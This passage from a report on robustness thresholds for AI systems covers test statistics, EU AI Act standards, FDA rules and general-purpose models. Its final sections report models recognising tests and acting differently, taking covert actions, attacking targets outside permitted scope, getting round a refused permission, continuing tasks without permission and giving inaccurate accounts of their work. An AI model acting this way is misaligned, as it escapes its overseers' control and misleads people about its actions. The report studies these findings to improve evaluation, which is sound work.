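The drop is still worth measuring. Under noise, A misses 10 ill patients in 100 instead of 4, and staff used to its normal performance would want to know that. A large drop also suggests that the model may do even worse in harsher conditions than those tested. If the losses grew in proportion to the noise, A and B would both find 72% of ill patients at four times the tested noise level.

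A minimum level is weak in a different way, because it depends on how difficult the test images are. A producer could reach 87% by choosing patients with advanced disease, whose lesions are easy to see. Such a choice affects the drop less, because the same patients appear on both sides of the comparison. It therefore makes sense to use the minimum level to decide whether the model is good enough, and the drop to decide whether its behaviour needs an explanation.

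A limit on the worst group protects patients whose poor results an average would hide, but it needs a lot of data. Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 90% in each of ten groups, and the test set has 20 ill patients per group. The chance that a given group scores 80% or less is about 13%, so the chance that at least one of the ten does is $1-0.87^{10}$, or about 75%. The model would usually appear to have a weak group when it has none. The producer should therefore collect enough patients in each group. It should also name the groups in advance, because dropping a group after seeing its result would defeat the purpose of the limit.

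### Deriving a limit from a safety target

The choice of 87% as the minimum, rather than 80% or 95%, still needs a justification. Pai shows how a producer can calculate such a figure from the harm a failure would cause. In aviation, regulatory guidance ties the acceptable frequency of a failure to its severity. A failure with minor effects, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload, may occur at most once in 1,000 flight hours on average. For the braking system that looks for no-entry signs during taxiing, the safety analysis converts this limit into the target mentioned earlier, a failure probability of at most 2 in 10,000.

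The system analyses 12 images as the aircraft approaches a sign, and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six of them. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability $p$, independently of the other images, then

$$P(\text{sign missed})=\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^i(1-p)^{12-i}$$

This probability reaches 2 in 10,000 when $p$ is about 12.4%. Pai sets the limit at 10%, which brings the probability down to about 0.5 in 10,000 and leaves a margin. The network therefore needs a sensitivity of at least 90% per image, far below the 99.98% the system must achieve per sign.

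By the same reasoning, the producer needs 26,393 independent test images to show that the true miss rate is within 1.2 percentage points (half the distance between 10% and 12.4%) of the measured one, with a 1 in 1,000 risk of error. Pai notes that the formula is pessimistic. A normal approximation reduces the number to about 6,800.

The calculation depends heavily on the images being independent, and Pai acknowledges that they are not. Successive images of the same sign look much alike, so if glare hides the sign in one, it will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, the network would either detect a sign in every image or miss it in every image. With a miss rate of 10%, the system would then miss one sign in ten, 500 times the target, even though the network met its per-image requirement.

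Pai replies that the assumption only sets the requirements, which the producer must then verify on realistic, dependent images. This is a fair answer as long as the producer also tests whole approaches against the per-sign target. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 2 in 10,000 fail would take about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure. The per-image requirement helps guide development, but meeting it doesn't prove that the system is safe.

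Pai leaves robustness to future work, and suggests dividing the tolerable error between robustness failures and all other errors. A simple version of this works for the X-ray model. Let $m_0$ be the share of ill patients it misses on normal images, $m_{\max}$ the largest share the clinic can accept overall, and $q$ the share of images with some disturbance. The largest acceptable drop in sensitivity on disturbed images is then

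$$d_{\max}=\frac{m_{\max}-m_0}{q}$$

If a model misses 10% of positive cases on normal images and a clinic can accept 11% overall, sensitivity on noisy images can fall by up to 5 points when they make up a fifth of the clinic's images, but by only 2 points when they make up half. A producer who sets one tolerance for all customers is therefore making an assumption about how often the disturbance occurs.

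The formula gives a bad answer for rare disturbances. If only 2% of images are noisy, it allows a drop of 50 points, and the model would find just 40% of the ill patients whose images are noisy. The producer also needs a minimum level for each group, for reasons of fairness that averages don't capture. The formula also can't settle whether the clinic should accept 11%, which depends on how harmful a missed case is, what other tests the patient will get, and how many false alarms staff can handle. The clinic and its patients can judge this better than the producer can.

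### Twenty tests and one verdict

ISO's rule compares the limit with the measured result, which differs from the true result by chance. If the true drop equals the limit, the model will pass about half the time. In the earlier rotation test, the measured drop was 3 points, but with 200 ill patients the producer could be 95% confident only that the true drop was below 5.8 points. With a limit of 5 points, the model passes under ISO's rule but fails under a rule that requires 95% confidence that the true drop is within the limit. The stricter rule is safer for patients because an uncertain result counts against release.

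A full assessment involves many such tests. Suppose there are 20, and each wrongly fails a sound model 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

If the tests were independent, a producer who required a pass on every one would reject most sound models. But tests are rarely independent, since they often use the same patients. If all 20 always had the same result, the chance of rejecting a sound model would be only 5%, so for tests that tend to agree, the chance is between 5% and the figure for independent tests.

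Statisticians often deal with this by making each test harder to fail. With a false failure rate of 0.25% per test, at most 5% of sound models would fail one or more of the 20 tests. But if the number of patients stays the same, unsound models also become more likely to pass.

A producer that requires a model to pass every test doesn't need to correct for the number of tests to limit wrong approvals. Suppose there are 20 tests, and a model with an unacceptable drop in performance has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that drop. A model that is unsound only under tilt must pass the tilt test to be approved, so its chance of approval is at most 5%, and the other 19 tests can only lower it. The producer would need a correction if passing one test were enough for approval, because a model that was unsound in all 20 respects would then have up to a 64% chance of passing at least one,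 assuming the tests are independent.

The better way to avoid failing sound models is to test on more patients. Suppose noise changes the output for 6% of ill patients but corrects as many errors as it introduces, so the true drop is zero. If the limit is 5 points, a test on about 260 ill patients wrongly fails this model 5% of the time and wrongly passes a model with a true drop of 5 points 5% of the time. With about 475 ill patients, the rate of wrong passes stays the same, and a model that is sound in all 20 respects passes all 20 independent tests 95% of the time. Going from one test to 20 therefore requires a test set less than twice as large. ISO's draft has no rule for combining the results of several tests, so the producer should also decide how to combine them before testing.

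### Thresholds chosen after the results

All these error rates assume that the threshold was set before the model was tested. If the producer measures a drop of 6.2 points and then sets the limit at 7, the model is certain to pass, whether it is sound or not. Requiring a pass on every test doesn't help, because the producer can set all 20 limits this way. Switching the metric from sensitivity to accuracy after seeing the results, or excluding the patients with the worst results, has much the same effect.

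Repeating a test makes an unsound model more likely to pass. If the model has a 5% chance of passing each time, and the producer tests it on a new sample after each failure, it has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

AESIA's guide to the EU's AI Act describes a six-step procedure for testing robustness. The provider sets objectives and metrics, plans experiments, runs them, analyses the results, interprets them, and decides whether the system is robust enough. If it isn't, the provider returns to an earlier step, where it may add metrics, rethink the experiments or change how it collects data, and repeats the process until the system reaches the goal. This is normal during development, when the provider uses failures to find what to repair. But the procedure could lead the provider to do the same with the final test, and a pass would then be very weak evidence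 that the system is robust.

A producer sometimes has a good reason to change a threshold, such as discovering that its noise simulation was twice as strong as intended. It should then record the original threshold, the result and the reason for the change, and run the corrected test on patients whose data it has not used before. An outsider can check this more easily if the producer gave a regulator or customer a dated test plan at the start.

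### What the AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act leaves the choice of threshold to producers. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise in their surroundings. The article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. It also requires measures against feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release, and, where appropriate, against adversarial examples.

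As Tamponi and colleagues point out, Article 15 of the EU AI Act contains no metrics or acceptability thresholds. Providers must declare the system's accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Article 15 does not require the same for robustness, though Article 13, on information for deployers, partly fills this gap. Under Article 15, the European Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which implies that legislators did not consider the existing ones sufficient.

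The wording is also hard to apply. A producer could nearly always make a model slightly more resilient with more data or a larger network, so "as resilient as possible" has no obvious end point. "Appropriate" allows the producer to stop improving the model at some point, but two producers of similar X-ray software could reasonably choose different tolerances, such as 2 and 6 points.

Producers now have longer to prepare. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk uses, such as software for employment decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. These dates are 16 and 12 months later than the original ones. If the X-ray model counts as high-risk, the 2028 date applies to it. In the text that amends the Act, the Council of the EU (2026)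 refers to delays in preparing standards.

### The missing European standard

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The standards are voluntary. According to the European Commission, if a system complies with a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements, and they have the burden of proving otherwise. Before listing a standard, the Commission checks that it accurately reflects the Act.

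No such standard for robustness exists yet. Robustness and accuracy used to share a draft, Part 2 of the planned standard EN 18229. The Serbian standards institute's *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2025) shows that comments on that draft closed on 6 January 2026. Accuracy has since become Part 4, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and robustness is to become Part 5. The German standards institute's *AI trustworthiness framework* (DIN) shows that work on Part 5 began on 4 August 2026 and lists no draft.

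Luxembourg's Portail Qualité now lists Part 2 as dealing with transparency. The German page for that part, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is still titled "Accuracy and robustness", but its abstract is about transparency. A producer who orders the draft by its title may therefore get a document on a different subject. The Spanish guide, last revised in December 2025, also names Part 2 as the future basis for assessing robustness.

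Work on robustness is behind work on cybersecurity, which Article 15 also covers. CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft on cybersecurity, went to the national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of having the standards available by the end of 2026. The robustness standard had no draft in August 2026 and will almost certainly miss that date. It might still be ready before the rules apply to medical devices in August 2028, but producers have to choose test methods and collect data well before then.

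How these bodies work also affects who decides. A small drafting group is faster, but fewer people have a say in the text before it reaches the wider committee. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a request that the Commission make the process more transparent. Tamponi and colleagues add that copyright restricts access to standards, so a patient may be unable to read the rule that determined how many missed cases were acceptable.

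### The Spanish guide

Until the standard exists, producers can use guidance such as AESIA's guide, which isn't legally binding. It came out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies try out the requirements. Under the guide, providers should set minimum levels of robustness in advance, give deployers the means to monitor them, and update the documentation and notify deployers if the system can no longer meet those levels. If the provider cannot adequately guarantee robustness, the system must be able to stop in a controlled way.

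One of the guide's examples is a system that helps a company decide which employees to promote. The design team selects four properties (reliability, stability, sensitivity and relevance), sets a threshold for each, and prepares validation data that it doesn't use in training. It finds that no formal method suits the system, so it combines statistical and empirical tests. It analyses the results with the AUC and lift, which compares the share of suitable candidates among the top-ranked employees with their share among all employees.

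The example gives no values for the thresholds, and only the design team sets them. Employees who might lose a promotion because of a small change in the wording of their records have an interest in the stability threshold. The choice of metrics is also doubtful if the company promotes everyone above a fixed score, because the AUC and lift can stay the same while all the scores fall.

### Medical devices in the United States

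The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also sets no general figure. Most AI devices reach the American market through a procedure in which the producer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The older device acts as a rough threshold. This ties the requirement to a device doctors already use, but small losses can add up. If each new device could be 2 points less sensitive than the last, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80% over five generations without any single step looking serious.

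In draft guidance published in January 2025, the FDA recommended that producers of AI-enabled device software provide test data independent of the development data, report results by patient subgroup, and measure the uncertainty of those results. For the X-ray model, the subgroup results would reveal a weakness on one group of patients that the average hides. The producer still has to propose the acceptance criteria and defend them to the agency.

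The FDA's approach to updates comes closer to fixing a threshold beforehand. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a producer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to the model, how the producer will test them, and the criteria they must meet. If the FDA authorises the plan, the producer can release an update that meets the criteria without submitting a new application. The producer of the X-ray model could, for example, plan to retrain it for a new detector and commit to at least 88% sensitivity on that detector's images. It couldn't lower that figure after seeing the results without going back to the FDA.

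### Standards for each sector or for all

Tamponi and colleagues argue that general standards can't define what counts as robust, because the relevant changes, metrics and thresholds depend on the use, the data and the model. They propose keeping general standards for shared principles and terminology, and adding standards for each domain that list the likely perturbations, their causes and possible remedies. Standards bodies would also maintain a public collection of test methods that producers could add to between official revisions. For chest X-rays, a domain standard could require tests on portable machines and set a minimum sensitivity for them, so a producer could no longer pass by testing only a 1% change in exposure.

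The Commission's standardisation request partly supports this. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the request allows specifications for particular domains and uses where relevant. Where a standard can't cover every purpose, it should at least offer a range of technical options and explain how to apply them.

The JRC, the Commission's research service, prefers a small number of general requirements that are clear and prescriptive enough for practical use, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible. But general standards are easier to maintain, and they cover products that don't fit into any established sector. They also let a company that sells the same image classifier to hospitals and factories organise its testing around one document. Standards bodies have struggled to finish even the general standards, and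 dozens of sector standards would compete for the same experts.

The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reports that in September 2025 the board overseeing the work postponed all new proposals not directly linked to the Commission's request. A proposal for a sector standard on robustness in medical imaging would therefore have had to wait unless it fell under that request.

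The two positions are compatible if general standards regulate the procedure and sector standards supply the figures. General standards can require producers to set thresholds before testing, count an uncertain result against the model and report results for every group, whether the model is used for X-rays or promotion decisions. A minimum sensitivity of 87% applies only to a particular disease and kind of patient. The general standards alone would be an improvement, because a hospital could compare two products even if their producers had chosen different tolerances.

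### Who does the testing

Under the AI Act, the provider of a promotion system assesses its own compliance. The Spanish guide includes a self-assessment questionnaire, so the same company can choose the thresholds, run the tests and judge the outcome. An outside body must assess some products, but a producer's right to assess itself doesn't lower the risk category. Mondaq reports that the Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 confirm this for toys and machinery.

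Self-testing has advantages, since the producer knows the model best and can run thousands of tests overnight. But the producer also loses money if a release is late, which gives it a reason to interpret doubtful results generously.

Even an honest producer will tend to overestimate its model if it picks the version that scored best in testing. Suppose it tests ten versions, each with a true sensitivity of 90%, on 200 ill patients each. By chance, the measured sensitivities will vary with a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. If they vary independently, the highest will be about 93% on average, but an independent tester with new patients would measure about 90% for that version. The difference is smaller, but doesn't disappear, if all the versions share one test set, because they then tend to fail on the same patients.

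Two results from earlier sections support this. Epic's first sepsis model did worse in external validation than in the company's own tests, and nearly all the models that Croce and Hein re-evaluated were less robust than their developers had reported. The outside evaluators tested the sepsis model on different patients and the other models with stronger attacks than the developers had used. A second team that only repeated the producer's tests on the producer's data would have found coding errors, but probably not these problems.

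The X-ray model would probably need assessment by a notified body, a private organisation that a public authority has approved for the task. Under the AI Act's original text, a notified body that isn't satisfied with the producer's tests must run adequate tests itself. It will probably rely on the producer's documents in most cases, since few notified bodies have their own collections of labelled X-rays. The producer also chooses and pays the notified body, which limits the body's independence.

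Tamponi and colleagues recommend public benchmarks and regulatory sandboxes as further outside checks. Benchmarks allow comparisons under equal conditions, but they quickly become outdated and may not contain the shift that matters. In a sandbox, a national authority supervises tests under real or nearly real conditions. A sandbox suits the X-ray model better, but the Act provides for general national sandboxes, and Tamponi and colleagues doubt that one design can meet every sector's needs.

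The hospital can also set its own threshold in the purchase contract. It could agree to keep the software only if the model finds at least 170 of 200 ill patients (85%) in a silent trial. A model with a true sensitivity of 90% would fail this trial about 1% of the time, and one with a true sensitivity of 80% would pass about 4% of the time. The hospital would have to wait until it had seen 200 ill patients, but the trial would use its own patients, and the producer could not choose them or change the threshold afterwards.

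## General-purpose models, whose uses are not fixed in advance

The X-ray model does one job, so its producer can list the patients, machines and exposures it has to handle. The producer of a general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can't make such a list, because the same model may write Java code for one customer, book a flight for another and pick out worrying sentences in radiology reports for a hospital. No table of attributes covers all these uses, and without an intended domain it is unclear which inputs count as unusual.

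Probably nobody can assess the robustness of a general-purpose model as a whole, but a producer can assess one behaviour at a time. A robustness claim needs only a target, a set of changes and a tolerance, which the producer can specify for each behaviour. For example, the producer can test whether the model still writes a working Java program when the task is reworded, or whether it asks before spending the user's money. A model that passes both tests may still perform very badly on radiology reports.

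### What takes the place of boundary conditions

Producers of general-purpose models publish limits, including limits on inputs, but these are much looser than the X-ray model's boundary conditions. Meta's model card for Llama 4 (2025) lists 12 supported languages, although the training data covered about 200. Use in other languages is out of scope unless a developer adapts the model. Polish is not on the list, so a hospital in Warsaw has no assurance from Meta about the model's answers in Polish, even if they look fluent.

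Producers also limit a model's use by forbidding some applications. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. This rules out a chatbot that diagnoses patients by itself but allows one that drafts findings for a radiologist. The policies don't specify for which diseases, scanners or patients the drafts will be good enough to use.

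The most specific limits apply to a model's actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that can operate a browser, email and other software for its user. A "confirmation policy" in the model's instructions lists when it must stop and get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. The model's environment also restricts it, for example through a log-in page or a second model that blocks risky commands. A producer can test whether the model stays within these limits without knowing what job a user will give it.

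OpenAI ran one of these tests in simulated workplaces, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions but always a safe way to finish the task. The figures are the share of runs with an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a leak of data:

| Model | Without the confirmation policy | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
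| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy is only text, but it more than halved the rate for the three older models and reversed the order of Luna and Sol. A deployer that replaces OpenAI's default instructions with its own could lose that protection. Astra depends on the policy much less overall, although its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3% with the policy. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, so these rates do not predict the rates in ordinary use.

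### Sensitivity to the wording of a prompt

People phrase the same request in countless ways. To find out how much this matters, a tester writes several versions of a prompt that mean the same thing and compares the results, much like an invariance test in CheckList. The versions may differ in wording, or only in format, such as capital letters, line breaks or a colon after "Answer". If $a_j$ is the model's accuracy with version $j$, the simplest summary is the spread:

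$$S=\max_j a_j-\min_j a_j$$

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar and colleagues found that changing only the format of a prompt moved the accuracy of Llama 2 13B by up to 76 percentage points on one task. The median spread was much smaller, at 7.5 points. They recommended that researchers report the range of scores over plausible formats instead of one score.

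Some of the spread in scores across prompt formats is due to chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in every format, and a tester tries ten formats on a different 200 questions each. The best and worst scores will differ by about 9 points on average, even though format has no effect. The tester can reduce this chance variation by using the same questions for every format, and should also repeat each prompt, because language models can give different answers to identical input.

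Scoring can also cause part of the spread. *Flaw or Artifact? Rethinking Prompt Sensitivity in Evaluating LLMs* (Hua et al., 2025) tested seven models, including members of the GPT and Gemini families, with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. Much of the apparent sensitivity arose because rigid scoring rules rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. When another language model judged the answers by their meaning, the results varied far less between templates. The variation still matters to a deployer whose software applies a similarly rigid rule, such as accepting only the single word "yes".

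How a producer should report the spread depends on who writes the prompts. Suppose a hospital uses a general-purpose model to find radiology reports that suggest tuberculosis, and the model's sensitivity averages 87% across 20 wordings of the prompt, with a range of 78% to 91%. If the hospital's software always sends the same prompt, only the figure for that prompt matters. If doctors type their own questions, the hospital needs the average and the low end.

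The robustness chapter in OpenAI's Astra card covers only jailbreaks and prompt injection, which are kinds of deliberate misuse and manipulation that producers look for by adversarial search. It does not cover honest questions that are clumsily worded, such as one a doctor might ask.

### How many words it takes to change a program

In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (last revised on 24 November 2026), Paul, Zhu and Bayley measure sensitivity to wording as a distance, the size of the smallest change to a single input that makes the model fail. They call this a "micro" assessment of operational robustness, which is robustness to natural variation without an attacker. A "macro" assessment compares average performance across scenarios, such as a car's accuracy in rain and in sunshine. They apply the micro assessment to models that write Java programs from English descriptions.

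For a task description $t$, let $d(x,t)$ be the distance between $t$ and a reworded version $x$. A version is safe if the model succeeds on it and on every version closer to $t$. The method then needs two distances:

$$\Delta(t)=\min\{d(x,t):x\text{ fails}\},\qquad \nabla(t)=\max\{d(x,t):x\text{ is safe}\}$$

Suppose a task has four rewordings, at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5, and the model fails only on the third. Then $\nabla=0.2$ and $\Delta=0.35$. The success at 0.5 doesn't count, because the model failed on a closer version. The two distances coincide for images, because a tester can change an image by as little as desired. But there may be no rewording at a distance between two others, so Paul and colleagues report both distances, each averaged over all tasks.

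For each task, the algorithm uses GloVe, a model that places words close together if people use them in similar contexts, to find the five nearest neighbours of each word in the description. It then builds paraphrases with up to five words replaced, which gave an average of 236 per task. The language model writes a program for each paraphrase, starting with the one nearest the original description. A testing tool generates inputs from the new program and from the one for the original description, and runs both programs on all of them. The search stops at the first difference in behaviour and records the distances of that paraphrase and of the last one whose program behaved the same as the original's. If no paraphrase causes a difference, the algorithm generates more.

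The search stops so early that it needed only 13 to 17 queries per task on average. Paul and colleagues prove that the result is exact if the set contains every possible rewording up to the first failure. In practice nobody can verify that it does, and a missing paraphrase can make the model look more robust than it is.

Researchers tested Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon on 900 tasks and concluded that, on average, a model produces an incorrect program once someone replaces two to three words. That figure depends on how the algorithm sorts the paraphrases. When it sorted them by the number of changed words, starting with one-word changes, the average at the first failure was 1.1 to 1.4 words. This means that for every model, changing a single word was enough to cause a failure in more than half of the tasks.

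The search looks for the nearest failure and usually passed a dozen or so successful paraphrases before finding one, so the result doesn't show that these models fail on half of all one-word changes. Many of the replacements are also bad synonyms. One example in the study turns "replace a specified character" into "replace a specified protagonist", which a programmer is unlikely to write. Paul and colleagues deliberately keep such cases because people do choose words badly. But neighbours in GloVe can also be opposites. If "ascending" becomes "descending", the program should change, but the algorithm would record a correct change as a failure.

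Under the formal definition, a model fails when its program for a reworded task behaves differently from its program for the original wording. A model that misunderstood the task from the start and wrote the same wrong program every time would therefore never fail. As with the constant X-ray program, the result needs a baseline, which here is the share of original tasks that the model solves.

Robustness was lower for programs with more branches and for advanced topics such as multi-threading, which seems plausible for newer models too. The evidence for the ranking of the models is weaker than the abstract suggests. With a distance based on meaning, Gemini Pro was significantly better than the other three, but Llama 2 did not differ significantly from Codex or Falcon. With most other distances, Gemini Pro could not be separated from the rest. A producer in 2026 can use the method, with a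 better source of synonyms, but should not expect these numbers from a current model, because all four models are years old.

### The testing set-up as a condition

A language model that plays a game or repairs software over many steps needs a program, called a harness, that passes it each new observation, carries out its actions and controls what it sees of earlier steps. The choice of harness can greatly change a model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model on the same day in September 2026, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

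In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests, and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. The Provider Adapter run scored higher and cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. Raising the effort to high added about 3 points there, while changing the harness added more than 30.

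The same effect occurred with GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the same two changes, retained reasoning and condensed conversations, for that model. Many reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra is far better in either case, but the reports attributed to the model a gain that came partly from the software around it.

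The higher of Astra's scores applies to deployers whose software keeps the reasoning between requests, and the lower to those whose software keeps only short notes. A robustness claim should therefore specify the harness, along with the prompt, tools and reasoning effort. A producer that has tested the model only in its own harness can't assume it will do nearly as well in a customer's, and a 37-point drop would exceed almost any tolerance.

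### Models that recognise a test

A language model may detect that it is being tested from cues such as invented company names, an implausible opportunity to misbehave or the familiar layout of a benchmark. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It makes test results a less reliable guide to how the model will behave in use, because the model may behave differently when it detects a test. Changing the noise in a chest X-ray, by contrast, does not indicate to an X-ray model that it is being tested.

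One way to measure whether a model can tell tests from real use is to ask it. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. This shows that the model can tell the difference when asked, but not how often it does so unprompted or whether it then acts differently.

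In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI to train OpenAI's models to consider rules against covert actions before acting. Covert actions include secretly breaking a restriction or withholding relevant information. In tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation looked like a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models took covert actions less often if it showed awareness of a test and more often if it did not. The researchers could not rule out that the models improved partly because they had become better at recognising tests.

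An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 6% of cases when it believes the task is real and in 1% when it suspects a test, and that it suspects 40% of tests. The measured rate is

$$0.4\times1\%+0.6\times6\%=4\%$$

If the next version recognises 90% of tests and is otherwise the same, the measured rate falls to 1.5%. The rate in real use is 6% for both versions, so the producer would report an improvement that customers would not see.

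A model that recognises a test may also behave worse in it than it would in deployment. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran GPT-6 Astra in simulated hacking exercises and found that it sometimes attacked targets outside the permitted scope. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model sometimes reasoned that such an action was harmless, and AISI noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced its behaviour. A model that breaks rules because an exercise is simulated might follow them in deployment. A producer who knows only that its model recognises tests therefore can't tell whether the results are too good or too bad.

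The most common measurement counts how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning. In the Astra card, OpenAI tracks a broader version that counts what it calls verbalised metagaming, which is reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor the model. The count misses anything the model doesn't write down. OpenAI also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A low count from a newer model is therefore weaker evidence than the same count from an older one.

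A more promising remedy is to make the test closely resemble real use. OpenAI simulated Astra's deployment on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and counted suspicious behaviour. Astra got about 53% fewer higher-severity flags than Sol. This test is similar to the silent trial of the X-ray model. It has the same weakness if customers differ from the test site, and OpenAI warns that outside use will differ from internal use. The flags also depend partly on the model's written reasoning.

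### Tests of authorised scope, and a release that OpenAI cancelled

Several of OpenAI's tests for Astra begin just after the model has run into a barrier. In one, a second model has refused permission for a command, and the tested model can stop, look for a safer alternative, or try to get round the refusal. Sol tried to get round it in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In another, the model meets an access error or a policy warning. Sol pursued the goal by other means in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. A third test gives the model extremely hard hacking exercises, with an easier target within reach in a part of the test system that it should leave alone. Sol went after that target in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did.

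OpenAI cautions that a zero on this test doesn't establish that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere. AISI's exercises support this caution, because the order of the two models was reversed. Astra completed an unauthorised attack on a simulated software supplier in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for Sol. Part of the difference may be skill, since AISI's figure counts only completed attacks and a weaker model may attempt one and fail. Still, producers who ran only one of these tests would reach opposite conclusions about which model keeps to its scope, depending on which test they ran.

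Later in September 2026, a result of this kind led OpenAI to stop the release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Both this article and Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quote Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

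The model had improved in another respect, giving up less often on difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain described the balance between persistence and staying within scope as hard to find. The two conflict because a model that has learned to keep trying may not distinguish a refused permission from an ordinary obstacle. A producer who measured only completed tasks would have concluded that the model was better.

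The decision shows that a producer can apply a threshold to a general-purpose model and act on it even when that means a real loss. The strictness of the threshold is harder to judge because Jain's published remarks contain neither a failure rate nor a limit. OpenAI later released a successor and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the card's main findings that the two new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness.

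OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because of inaccurate reporting, but it evidently tolerates some. The regression in GPT-6.2 may have been much smaller. Without figures for GPT-6.1, an outsider can't tell whether the model improved or OpenAI changed its standard. If GPT-6.2 more often recognises that it is being tested, equal scores are weaker evidence that the two models behave the same way.

### Whether the producer or the deployer should test

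The hospital that wants help with its radiology reports could argue, with good reason, that none of these results applies to it and that only an assessment of its own application is meaningful. It can fix the prompt, language, harness and model version, which removes most of the variation described above. This leaves a narrow system with proper boundary conditions, which the hospital can test on reports from 200 ill patients like any other product. The EU's AI Act is consistent with this argument, since a company or hospital that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use can itself take on the duties of a provider.

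Deployers can't find every important fault through their own testing. Suppose a model takes a harmful unauthorised action once in 10,000 tasks. A hospital that tries 2,000 tasks has an 82% chance of never seeing it, while a producer that runs 54,000 should see about five cases. The producer can also read reasoning that customers may never see, and retrain the model if it finds a fault. A small clinic can do none of this. If each deployer tested separately, thousands would have to discover the same fault, some after it had done damage.

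The case for testing each application seems right about task performance, since the hospital can't learn from a general score how many suspicious reports the model will miss when reading its radiologists' prose. The case for testing by the producer is stronger for behaviour that is rare, harmful and similar across uses, such as exceeding permissions or misreporting work. Even there, the producer's figures apply to its own set-up. The confirmation policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and a deployer who writes its own instructions can't know which rate is closer to its own. It would help if producers released these tests with the results so that deployers could rerun them with their own instructions and tools.

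The hospital can also limit what the model is able to do. If the model only reads a report and returns "suspicious" or "not suspicious", with no browser, email or access to patient records, it cannot make a payment or leak data through those tools. The hospital still has to count the patients the model misses, but it no longer depends on the producer's assurance about most other failures.
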